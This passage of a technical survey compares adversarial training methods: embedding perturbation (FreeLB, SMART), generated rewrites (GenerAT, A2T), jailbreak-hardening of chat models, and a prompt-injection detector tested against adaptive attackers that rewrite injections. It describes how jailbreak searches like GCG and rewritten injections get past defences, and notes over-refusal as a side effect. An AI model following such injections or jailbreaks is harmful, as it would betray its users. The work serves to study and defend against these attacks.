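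| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

For two of the models, the four human annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the labels. They judged only 50 pairs per method, and some of the unconfirmed labels may be ties, since annotators could rate two answers as equally good. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron often hid gibberish in a long answer, and the judge, Llama 405B, preferred the ordinary answer in only 24% of cases. Bukharin and colleagues warn that attacks may fool language-model judges too. The judge and the attacked model both belong to the Llama family, so a plausible cause is that they share weaknesses. The scoring rule may also partly explain the low figure, because it counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

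The labels were good enough to improve training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. In tests with real preference data, a chat model trained with the retrained reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Adding more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. The process took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

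The method cannot find a bad answer that both reward models score highly. When the attack stops working, the target may have become robust, or the second model may share its remaining errors.

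## Adversarial training by perturbing embeddings

Instead of generating and labelling new text, a defender can perturb the classifier's word embeddings. The defender shifts a review's embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the shifted vectors with the review's original label. The inner maximum of the min–max objective becomes a short calculation that needs no second model.

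### One training step

1. Look up the embedding of every word in the text and join them into one long list of numbers, $v$.
2. Run the classifier on $v$, compute the loss $L$ against the correct label $y$, and backpropagate as far as $v$. The result is the gradient $g = \nabla_v L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases.
3. Move a bounded distance uphill, to $v + \delta$.
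4. Run the classifier on $v + \delta$, compute the loss against the same label $y$, and update the classifier's weights. Most versions also include the loss on the unaltered text.

For a small move, the new loss is about $L + g\cdot\delta$. The best $\delta$ depends on what the bound $\epsilon$ limits. If it limits the total length of the move, the best choice is to go straight along the gradient, which gives the L2 step:

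$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

If $\epsilon$ limits the change in each number separately, the best choice is to change every number by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is the sign step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Suppose a one-word text has a two-number embedding, the gradient is (3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so the L2 step is 0.1 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the loss by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The sign step is (0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.7. It raises the loss more because its length is 0.14, while the L2 step's is 0.1. This difference in length grows with the number of coordinates. In a text of 20 words with 768 numbers each, a sign step with $\epsilon = 0.1$ has a length of 12.4, while the L2 step's length is still 0.1, so bounds from papers that use different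 steps are not comparable.

The new point need not be the embedding of any word. In the Gumbel-softmax example, the embeddings are (1.0, 0.2) for "great", (0.4, 0.6) for "fine" and (0.2, 0.8) for "decent". If the text is "fine", the L2 step leads to (0.46, 0.68). The nearest other word, "decent", is 0.28 away from "fine", so a move of 0.1 cannot reach it. "Decent" also lies in a poor direction for an attacker, because by the same linear estimate, replacing "fine" with "decent" raises the loss by only 0.2, although it moves the vector almost three times as far as the L2 step.

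### Miyato's two versions

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this method from images to text. They trained an LSTM to minimise the sum of the loss on the original embeddings and the loss after an L2 step:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid v) - \log p_\theta(y\mid v+\delta)$$

The network could make the second term have little effect by learning embeddings so long that a move of length $\epsilon$ barely changes them. To prevent this, they rescaled the embeddings so that each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text.

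Their second version, virtual adversarial training, doesn't use the label, so the classifier can also train on unlabelled reviews. It replaces the second term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions before and after the move, and chooses the move that makes this divergence large. The calculation has to start from a small random move, because with no move the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero.

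On IMDB, the error rate on ordinary test reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with the first version and 5.91% with the second. Random shifts of the embeddings helped less, giving 7.20% with labelled reviews alone and 6.78% with unlabelled ones added. Miyato and colleagues explain that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Their model represents an average IMDB review of 239 words with about 61,000 numbers, so a random step typically changes the loss by only about 1/250 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. On a smaller set of short film reviews, however, virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, perhaps because the loss on the many unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on the few labelled ones.

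All these figures measure clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only to reduce overfitting, not as a defence, because the perturbed vector matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

### FreeLB and SMART

A single step follows the gradient at the starting point, which may be a poor guide further away. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, take several smaller steps. Starting from a small random shift, the method repeats the following $K$ times: run the classifier forward and backward on the shifted embeddings, save the gradient for the weights, and move the shift uphill, pulling it back if its length exceeds $\epsilon$. It then updates the weights once, with the average of the saved gradients. This approximately minimises

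$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in I_t} L(\theta, v+\delta_t, y)\right]$$

where $I_t$ contains the shifts that the method can reach in $t$ steps without exceeding $\epsilon$. The saving comes from the weight gradients. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings yields the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, but ordinary multi-step training uses only the last one. FreeLB uses them all, so the classifier trains on $K$ versions of each text.

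Zhu and colleagues also say they are interested in generalisation, not security. Their method raised BERT-base's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, from 88.5 to 88.8. It also made the classifier's loss less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. On one GLUE task, the largest rise in loss that a 2,000-step search found within a small distance of an input was typically 0.0003, compared with 0.0005 after ordinary fine-tuning.

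Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty on changes in the prediction:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, v, y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the classifier's prediction for $v$, $Q$ is its prediction for $v+\delta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The bound of 0.00001 applies to each number in $\delta$ separately. With the published settings, SMART takes one uphill step up to 100 times longer than the bound and then clips it, so most numbers end at the limit and the result is close to a sign step. SMART has a second penalty, which keeps the predictions close to those made with a running average of earlier weights.

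The aim was again to prevent overfitting when training data is scarce. On RTE, an entailment task with only 2,500 training examples, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy still reached 70.8% without the perturbation penalty, so most of that gain doesn't depend on perturbing embeddings. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, removing the penalty reduced the gain from 1.1 points to 0.3.

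Jiang and colleagues did test SMART on one kind of hostile text, the human-written attacks in Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa-large trained with SMART on that dataset classified 56.9% of the test attacks correctly, compared with 51.9% for the model Nie and colleagues had trained on the same data. As in Sinha and colleagues' tests, the attacks were written for earlier models, and nobody wrote new ones against the SMART model.

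The table compares the computation needed for one weight update on one labelled text. The counts for Miyato's versions and SMART follow from their algorithms if the software reuses every result it can.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What it trains the classifier to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | Predict the label |
| Miyato, with label | 2 | 2 | Also predict the label after one L2 step |
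| Miyato, virtual | 3 | 3 | Also keep its prediction after one L2 step |
| FreeLB | $K$ | $K$ | Predict the label at $K$ shifted points |
| SMART | 4 | 3 | Also keep its prediction after one near-sign step |

### From small moves to real rewrites

The method's main attraction is that it takes little computation. It needs two or three extra passes, whereas TextFooler needs about a thousand queries for one IMDB review. The engineer also doesn't have to train a generator, keep it fluent or stop it from repeating itself, and has few settings to choose. Miyato and colleagues added only one, the bound $\epsilon$.

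Zhu and colleagues deal with the labelling problem by bounding the shift and assuming that the correct label stays the same, which is plausible only if the bound is small. They considered word replacement less suitable because it was unclear how to guarantee correct labels without human evaluation. But nobody can check the assumption for embeddings by reading, because the shifted vectors are not text.

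A small bound on the perturbation excludes most of what an attacker does, as a rough calculation with Miyato's settings shows. After rescaling, a typical embedding of 256 numbers has a length of about 16. The bound for the whole review was about 5, which is 2% of the length of the vector formed by joining all the review's embeddings. In the LSTM trained without perturbations, "good" and "bad" had a cosine distance of 0.361, so two vectors of typical length at that cosine distance would be 13.6 apart. Even if the whole perturbation were applied to one word, it would cover little more than a third of that distance.

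A larger bound would produce false labels. In the same LSTM, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", ahead of "excellent" and "nice". A bound wide enough to include "excellent" would also include "bad", and the classifier would have to treat "bad" as praise. Training with small perturbations partly corrected the embeddings, moving "bad" down to 19th place.

Zhu and colleagues describe their simulated attacker as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can produce vectors that no word has. This is true only for edits whose vectors lie within the bound on the perturbation. A word swap may fall outside that bound, and a paraphrase that adds, removes or reorders words changes many vectors at once. Perturbation also can't change the number of vectors, as adding or removing words can.

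In *Virtual Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested how well this training protects against attacks that replace actual words. They fine-tuned BERT-base in several ways and attacked each classifier with BERT-Attack. Because memory was limited, they tested SMART's perturbation penalty without its second penalty. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Training | Yelp reviews | IMDB | News topics | Short film reviews |
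|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.7 | 31.0 | 32.7 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 40.0 | 13.7 | 30.1 | 24.0 |
| SMART's penalty | 43.7 | 11.0 | 40.3 | 22.6 |
| Virtual data augmentation | 53.3 | 30.7 | 45.0 | 33.9 |

FreeLB and SMART's penalty made the classifier easier to fool on Yelp and IMDB, although clean accuracy hardly changed. The IMDB results come from only 300 reviews, but a drop of more than 17 points is too large to be chance. On news topics and short reviews, the two methods gave mixed results. A classifier can therefore become more robust to small changes in its embeddings even as word substitutions fool it more often.

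### Keeping perturbations near real words

Zhou and colleagues suspect that gradient steps move embeddings away from anything a word could mean, so their method builds each new vector from real embeddings. A masked language model uses the whole text to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is at each position. The new vector is a blend of the words' embeddings weighted by these probabilities, as in Gumbel-softmax. Random noise added to the weights gives a different blend each time.

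If the weights at the position of "great" are 0.7 for "great", 0.2 for "fine" and 0.1 for "decent", the new vector is (0.80, 0.34). No word lies there either, but the point is inside the triangle formed by the three words. As in SMART, training minimises the classifier's ordinary loss plus a penalty for changing its prediction. The method doesn't use the classifier's gradient to choose the new vector, so it doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes.

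The published formula for the weights cannot be quite right. It adds the noise to the probabilities and then applies a softmax. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words this would give every word almost the same weight, and the mixture would be close to the average of the whole vocabulary. Either the noise should be added to the language model's raw scores, or the vectors are much further from the intended words than the paper suggests.

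The method clearly helped on news topics and short film reviews, but its gain on Yelp could be chance, and it had no effect on IMDB. The test may also favour the method, because BERT-Attack takes its substitute words from a masked language model too. Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing each mixture with the single most probable word. The single word did about as well as mixing on news topics (47.8% accuracy under attack against 46.8%), but worse on a set of sentence pairs (16.0% against 20.6%).

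### Large language models

In work on chat models, the aim has moved from generalisation to robustness. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model gives a harmful answer it would normally refuse. Searching for such prompts during training is slow for the same reason as searching for word substitutions, so Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training in 2024, which perturbs the embeddings of a harmful prompt instead. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective in a form equivalent to

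$$\min_\theta\; -w\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a_{\text{safe}}\mid v+\delta)}{p_\theta(a_{\text{harm}}\mid v+\delta)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid x)\big]$$

- $v$ holds the embeddings of a harmful prompt, and $\delta$ is the shift that makes the harmful answer $a_{\text{harm}}$ most probable, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the move of each token.
- $a_{\text{safe}}$ is a safe reply, which takes the place of the correct label.
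- $x$ and $a$ are an ordinary request and its answer. This term keeps the model from refusing everything.
- $w$ is the weight on the first term.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested such models on real prompts, using four kinds of attack: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated searches, AutoDAN and GCG. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 85.6% of attacks succeeded on average before the training. Afterwards, 5.0% succeeded against the published version of the hardened model and 7.5% against the researchers' own reproduction. Training on small changes to the vectors can therefore protect a model against real text, in contrast to the IMDB results for FreeLB. GCG, which adds a string of optimised tokens to the prompt, remained the most effective attack, succeeding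 on 22.5% of prompts against the reproduction.

Zhang and colleagues then developed WARDEN, which changes how the training combines the losses on different prompts. Instead of averaging them equally, it weights each prompt in proportion to $\exp(L/c)$, where $L$ is the prompt's loss and $c$ is a positive number that adjusts during training. With losses of 0.5 and 2.5, the prompt with the higher loss gets 88% of the weight when $c = 1$ and 55% when $c = 10$. The better of two versions reduced the average attack success rate on Zephyr-7B from 7.5% to 3.9%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the evaluation used only 40 harmful requests. Most of the difference comes from the GCG attack, which succeeded on five requests instead of nine. GCG had succeeded on six against the published model without WARDEN.

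Stronger training can also make a model refuse too much. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate to zero, but the model's score on 40 simple harmless queries fell to 65%.

Fu and Wang offer a theory of why perturbing embeddings during training helps against prompts made of tokens. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input, and prove an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters some of those examples. The limit falls as training allows larger perturbations. It also depends on the embedding matrix, and is lowest when the matrix stretches its inputs neither too much nor too little in any direction. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty that evens out the stretching, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks. The proof gives a plausible mechanism,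 but lowering an upper limit on the error does not guarantee a lower error, and a chat model is far more complicated than the one in the proof.

### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), perturbs the activations of a language model's hidden layer instead of its embeddings. It doesn't need prompts known to cause failures. The calculation is the same as before, with these activations in place of $v$. Backpropagation only has to reach that layer to find the perturbation, which saves some computation.

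In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) apply the shift even later, in a prompt-injection detector. A frozen language model turns each sentence of a web page or message into an embedding that also reflects the user's request and the surrounding text, and a small classifier labels the sentence malicious or benign. Training adds slight random noise to the embeddings of malicious sentences, then shifts them with a sign-gradient step so that they look more benign. The gradient passes only through the small classifier, so each step takes very little compute.

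Liu and colleagues tested the detector with an adaptive attacker that repeatedly rewrote its injections against an agent the detector protected. Without adversarial training, 8.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks. With it, the rate could fall to zero, though the agent completed modestly fewer tasks. Training on perturbed embeddings achieved nearly the same balance of security and usefulness as training on paraphrases from a language model, even though the perturbed embeddings need not match any text. Sentence embeddings may suit the method better than word embeddings, because encoders usually place sentences with similar meanings close together, so a small perturbation is more likely to resemble a paraphrase. The benefit varied widely between tasks. In banking, attack success fell sharply with almost no loss of usefulness, but in tasks on GitHub, a site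 for sharing code, it fell only slightly and the agent became much less useful.

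## Generated text and embedding perturbation compared

A fair comparison would start with two copies of one classifier and one set of labelled texts. With equal compute, one copy would train on perturbed embeddings and the other on text from a generator that learns to fool it. New attackers would then try to fool each copy. Three studies come close to this design. GenerAT (2023) and a prompt-injection detector from August 2026 use generators that were not trained to attack. Yoo and Qi's A2T trains classifiers on word substitutions and has no embedding-perturbation baseline.

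### How GenerAT picks its words

*Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) introduces GenerAT, which uses the classifier's gradient to help choose real replacement words. GenerAT starts from DeBERTa-v3, which was trained as a pair of networks. A small generator fills in hidden words, and a larger discriminator learns to tell which words in the result are replacements. In GenerAT, the discriminator becomes the classifier and the generator becomes the attacker.

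1. Run the classifier on the text, backpropagate the loss to the word embeddings, and compute a sign step.
2. Hide some of the words at random.
3. Add the sign step to the embeddings of the partly hidden text and pass the result to the generator. Both networks use the same embedding table, so the generator can read vectors that came from the classifier.
4. Draw a word from the generator's predictions for each hidden position and insert it.
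5. Update the classifier on the original and the altered text.

In the paper's illustration, "I like this funny movie" becomes "I enjoy this funny film". The gradient affects the choice of words only indirectly, so a shift that raises the classifier's loss may not lead the generator to a word that raises it. No step checks whether the altered text fools the classifier. The generator also isn't rewarded for fooling it, so this is not co-training.

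The classifier minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{PTD}} + 4\,L_{\text{SKL}}$$

- $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the original text.
- $L_{\text{PTD}}$ is the loss for perturbed token detection, in which the classifier marks each word of the altered text as original or replaced.
- $L_{\text{SKL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the two texts, added up in both directions as in SMART.

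If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the original text and 0.20 on the altered text, $L_{\text{SKL}}$ is 2.51. With its weight of 4, it adds 10.0 to the total loss, while the task loss adds 0.1.

The divergence term doesn't use the label, but it carries the same risk as an inherited label because it pushes the classifier to keep its answer. Zhao and Mao left out a check on meaning to save time and because they found that a suitable threshold differed between datasets. In one of their examples, two questions about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station mean nearly the same thing. In the altered pair, one question is about Mars and the other is about the "International Flight Station". A classifier that detects duplicate questions should change its answer here, but the divergence term discourages it from doing so. Perturbed token detection doesn't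 have this problem, since comparing the two texts shows exactly which words changed.

### Where GenerAT's 39 points come from

Zhao and Mao tested GenerAT on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts from five language-understanding datasets. Its makers used 14 kinds of attack and had people check the results. GenerAT's average accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 40.7% for FreeLB, the multi-step embedding method. However, the GenerAT figure comes from DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 436 million parameters and is a much stronger model than the one used for FreeLB, BERT-base, which has 110 million. Zhao and Mao nonetheless take the gap as evidence that perturbing embeddings is a poor fit for text.

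| Model and training | Average accuracy | Gain over plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, plain fine-tuning | 38.6 | – |
| BERT-base, FreeLB | 40.7 | 2.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, plain fine-tuning | 66.9 | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, generated words and divergence penalty | 71.1 | 4.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, perturbed token detection | 73.7 | 6.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, full GenerAT | 80.1 | 13.2 |

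DeBERTa scores 66.9% without adversarial training, 26 points above FreeLB's result. So about 26 of the 39 points come from the base model and about 13 from GenerAT.

The gains over each model's own baseline are a better guide, though still a rough one. FreeLB cut BERT's errors by about 3%, and the generated words with the divergence penalty cut DeBERTa's by about 13%. Zhao and Mao did not run FreeLB on DeBERTa, where it might have helped more or less than it did on BERT.

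Perturbed token detection gives the larger single gain, in a version that omits the gradient-guided attack. Presumably the generator then fills in the hidden words in the ordinary way. If so, learning to spot ordinary replacements helped more than training on words chosen with the classifier's gradient. DeBERTa-v3 learned this same task before fine-tuning, so the gain may come from helping the model retain what it had already learned. The ablation so far gives only modest support to the idea that GenerAT works by finding the classifier's weaknesses.

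Zhao and Mao apparently chose the two loss weights on AdvGLUE's RTE data, one of the five datasets in the average. Leaving RTE out doesn't weaken the result, since the average on the other four rises 13.9 points, from 64.0% to 77.9%. A more serious limitation is that AdvGLUE is a fixed collection, so these scores don't show how GenerAT would do against an attacker who can query it.

Zhao and Mao did run one live attack, TextFooler. GenerAT kept an accuracy of 75.6% on IMDB and 44.0% on AG News, a news-topic dataset, while FreeLB on BERT kept 7.3% and 20.1%. The base models differ here too, and there is no figure for plain DeBERTa. With plain fine-tuning, RoBERTa kept 25.2% on IMDB and BERT kept 2.8%, so a stronger base model can account for a large gap without adversarial training.

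GenerAT averaged 92.4% accuracy on unaltered text. Zhao and Mao conclude that the method doesn't reduce accuracy on such text, but they give no baseline score for plain fine-tuning of DeBERTa on the same text.

### Perturbed features and paraphrases in one detector

Liu and colleagues' prompt-injection detector allows a closer comparison because they hardened the same trained classifier in two ways, using the same original data, the same loss and three passes of fine-tuning for each.

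The detector represents a sentence by 2,048 numbers. The first half is the embedding of the sentence alone. The second half is the difference between the embeddings of the user's request and document with and without the sentence. A small network with two hidden layers uses these numbers to classify the sentence as malicious or not.

In one version, Liu and colleagues perturb the embedding of each malicious sentence. They limit each change to 25% of the average absolute value in that half of the embedding, and they recompute the perturbation for every batch as the classifier changes. In the other version, they prompt a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write three paraphrases of each injection in each of seven styles while preserving the attack's goal. They generated the paraphrases once, before fine-tuning, so only the perturbations respond to the classifier's mistakes.

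In the test, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote each injection over six rounds. After each round, it received feedback on whether the attack had worked against the protected agent. The table gives results on AgentDojo as percentages, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. "Tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, and $\alpha$ is the mixing ratio.

| $\alpha$ | Perturbation: tasks | Perturbation: attack success | Paraphrases: tasks | Paraphrases: attack success |
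|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 57.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 41.5 | 2.1 | 20.5 | 0.0 |

The same $\alpha$ has a stronger effect with paraphrases, so the fair comparison is at equal attack success rates. With perturbation at $\alpha = 0.1$, 1.9% of attacks succeed and the agent completes 44.0% of tasks. Interpolating linearly between the two nearest paraphrase results gives about 46% of tasks completed at the same attack success rate. The two trade-off curves are therefore nearly the same, with a small advantage for paraphrases.

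Setting $\alpha$ too high does more harm in paraphrase training than in embedding perturbation. Only paraphrases brought attack success on AgentDojo down to zero, but even at $\alpha = 0.05$ the agent lost more than a quarter of the tasks it had been completing. Attack success is already zero at that setting, so raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 can't reduce it further, and completed tasks fall from 41.7% to 24.6%.

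Results look similar with two other agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. At $\alpha = 0.05$, paraphrase training stopped every attack on AgentDojo for both agents, while perturbation left attack success rates of 1.5% and 2.2%, respectively. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each agent completed about 22% of tasks with paraphrase training, compared with 35% and 48% with perturbation.

### Variation between seeds and task suites

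Liu and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the standard deviation of attack success on AgentDojo was 0.4 points for perturbation and 0.2 for paraphrases, so the 0.3-point difference between the methods could be due to chance. The 2.1-point difference at $\alpha = 0.05$ is much larger than the spread across seeds.

These small spreads understate the uncertainty, because every run started from the same base detector. When Liu and colleagues trained the base detector with four seeds, the share of completed tasks had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A different starting detector could shift both curves by more than the distance between them, and might change which is ahead.

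The averages also hide large differences between the six task suites. The next table gives the results for each suite at $\alpha = 0.05$, where "tasks" means the share of tasks completed while the adaptive attacker was active. The first three suites belong to AgentDojo and the others to AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with longer tasks.

| Suite | No adversarial training: tasks / attacks | Perturbation: tasks / attacks | Paraphrases: tasks / attacks |
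|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 48.6 / 5.6 | 46.5 / 3.2 | 52.1 / 0.0 |
| Slack | 48.6 / 14.3 | 39.8 / 3.2 | 30.1 / 0.0 |
| Travel | 50.0 / 4.3 | 19.9 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 0.0 |
| GitHub | 30.0 / 8.3 | 16.5 / 4.3 | 6.7 / 4.3 |
| Shopping | 10.0 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Daily life | 15.5 / 14.0 | 8.3 / 4.5 | 5.0 / 0.7 |

In banking, paraphrases were better on both measures. On GitHub tasks, the two methods allowed the same share of attacks, but the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with perturbation. In shopping, both detectors removed so much text that the agent completed nothing. Liu and colleagues generated their training data from examples of banking, Slack and travel tasks, so the AgentDyn suites contain unfamiliar tools and requests. That may be why adversarial training reduced task completion so much there.

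Some of that drop in task completion may not come from the adversarial examples. On AgentDyn without attacks, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with the base detector. At $\alpha = 0.001$, where adversarial examples have a thousandth of the weight, it completed 27.3% with perturbation and 27.8% with paraphrases. Every version except the base detector had three extra passes of fine-tuning. A control with those passes and $\alpha = 0$ would show whether the extra training alone caused the drop.

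Adversarial training does more than make the detector stricter. Lowering the base detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 also blocks more text, without retraining. Averaged across the AgentDyn suites, 6.9% of attacks succeeded at the lower threshold, and the agent completed 18.3% of tasks. With embedding perturbation at $\alpha = 0.01$, the same share of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 24.7% of tasks.

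### What a frozen encoder leaves out

The near-tie may be largely due to the detector's design. Its text encoder stays frozen, so a paraphrase can affect training only by giving the small network a somewhat different list of 2,048 numbers, as a perturbation also does. Either method can move the boundary between malicious and benign vectors but can't change how the encoder converts a sentence into a vector.

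Fine-tuning a BERT classifier trains the whole network, so training on a rewrite that reverses two clauses can adjust every layer to treat both orders alike. A small shift in each token's embedding does not change the order. The detector study therefore supports perturbing sentence embeddings above a frozen encoder, but it provides little evidence about methods such as FreeLB, which perturb the embeddings of single tokens. When Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested those methods, word substitutions sometimes fooled the hardened classifier more often than they fooled the original classifier.

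### A2T as the cheap search

Yoo and Qi used readable text to defend BERT without training a generator. They attacked the training text with A2T, their faster synonym search, and trained BERT for one pass on clean text and three on a mix of clean and attacked text. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after A2T training. Of the attacks, BAE takes its substitute words from BERT's predictions, PWWS from WordNet and PSO from HowNet.

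| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 |

On IMDB, the training helped against every attack, including those that draw on other sources of words. On short film reviews, it hardly helped against anything except A2T and PSO, and TextFooler did slightly better on Yelp after the training. A2T strictly limits its edits, so an attack with looser limits can use many substitutions that the classifier never saw in training.

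The experiment also shows how much it matters whether training texts target the classifier's errors. As a control, Yoo and Qi trained BERT on about the same number of untargeted rewrites, made by translating reviews into German and back. On IMDB, this lowered A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, while A2T training lowered it to 12.7%. Against a variant of A2T that takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions, translation lowered the success rate from 76.6% to 68.8%, and A2T training lowered it to 61.7%. The advantage of targeting was 20 percentage points against the attack used in training but only 7 against the variant. SSMBA, another untargeted rewriting method, lowered the variant's success rate to 59.6%, slightly better than A2T training.

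Clean accuracy rose in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, by about half a point at most. When Yoo and Qi trained with the variant that uses BERT's predictions, BERT's clean accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. They suspect that the predicted words often changed the meaning, which made the labels wrong. GenerAT has fewer checks and also takes its words from a model that predicts hidden words, so the missing baseline for its clean accuracy matters.

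### Testing with adaptive attackers

Testing a retrained classifier on attacks saved from the old one can make it look much safer than it is. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 IMDB examples on which TextFooler had fooled the original BERT classifier. A classifier trained with A2T labelled 94.0% of them correctly, but when TextFooler attacked that classifier directly, it succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. The saved examples depended on the old classifier's mistakes, and TextFooler found different mistakes in the new one.

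An adaptive attacker adjusts its attack to the particular defence. Rerunning TextFooler is a limited form of this, because it queries the current classifier but always makes the same kind of edit. The attacker in the detector study could rewrite an injection freely and try another approach when one failed. This freedom makes a large difference against some defences. When Liu and colleagues tested PIGuard, an existing injection detector, on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded with the benchmark's standard attack text, but 26.7% succeeded after the attacker rewrote it. In the banking suite, the figure rose from zero to 56.2%. For Liu and colleagues' own detector without adversarial training, the average rose from zero to 8.0%.

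Adaptive attacks are not always stronger, however. Without a defence, standard attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time and rewritten ones 52.5%. Against a defence called Segment, rewriting lowered the success rate from 53.8% to 22.9%. A real attacker could use whichever version works, so an evaluation should run both and count an injection as successful if either works.

The kind of attacker used in a test can also favour one training method. Liu and colleagues' attacker is a language model that rewrites injections, and one of their two detectors was trained on injections rewritten by another language model. This may have given paraphrase training a small advantage, even though the two models came from different companies. Similarly, a test with word substitutions would favour A2T.

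A fair comparison of generated text and embedding perturbation therefore needs several attackers. One should search for word substitutions, another should rewrite freely with feedback, and a third should be a new generator trained against each finished classifier. Every attacker should get the same number of attempts against both classifiers. Liu and colleagues allowed six rounds of rewriting, and an attacker with a hundred might find weaknesses in either detector that six rounds don't reveal.

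### Costs and risks

| | Trained generator | Embedding perturbation | A2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training the generator, then one generation per text; more training whenever the classifier changes | A few extra passes through the classifier per update | About 6 seconds per IMDB review, for a fifth of the training texts |
| Label risk | High without a check, because a rewrite can change anything | Low for small shifts, but impossible to check by reading | Moderate with synonyms, higher with predicted words |
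| Range of edits | Any rewrite, including new, missing and reordered words | Small shifts in existing tokens | Replacement of single words |
| Can people read the attacks? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clean accuracy | Rose in 19 of 23 cases with TPRL | FreeLB raised BERT-base's GLUE score by 1.1 points | Rose in 6 of 8 cases, by about half a point at most |

The last row can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and datasets differ. Not all embedding methods or generators behave like the examples here.

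The comparison in the compute row depends on the number of texts. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, so attacking a fifth of them once takes about 6.7 hours at their measured speed, and three passes take 20 hours. The actual time is higher because they replaced failed attacks with new attempts. Attacking more of the data may not be worthwhile, since attacking a fifth gave a more robust classifier than attacking larger shares in their IMDB test. Training a generator first saves compute only if it then attacks many texts, while embedding perturbation multiplies the compute for fine-tuning by a fixed factor, however many texts there are.

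GenerAT falls between these columns. It does not run a search or train the generator. It needs roughly three times the classifier computation of ordinary fine-tuning, plus a pass through the small generator. Its attacks are readable, but it can only replace words one for one.

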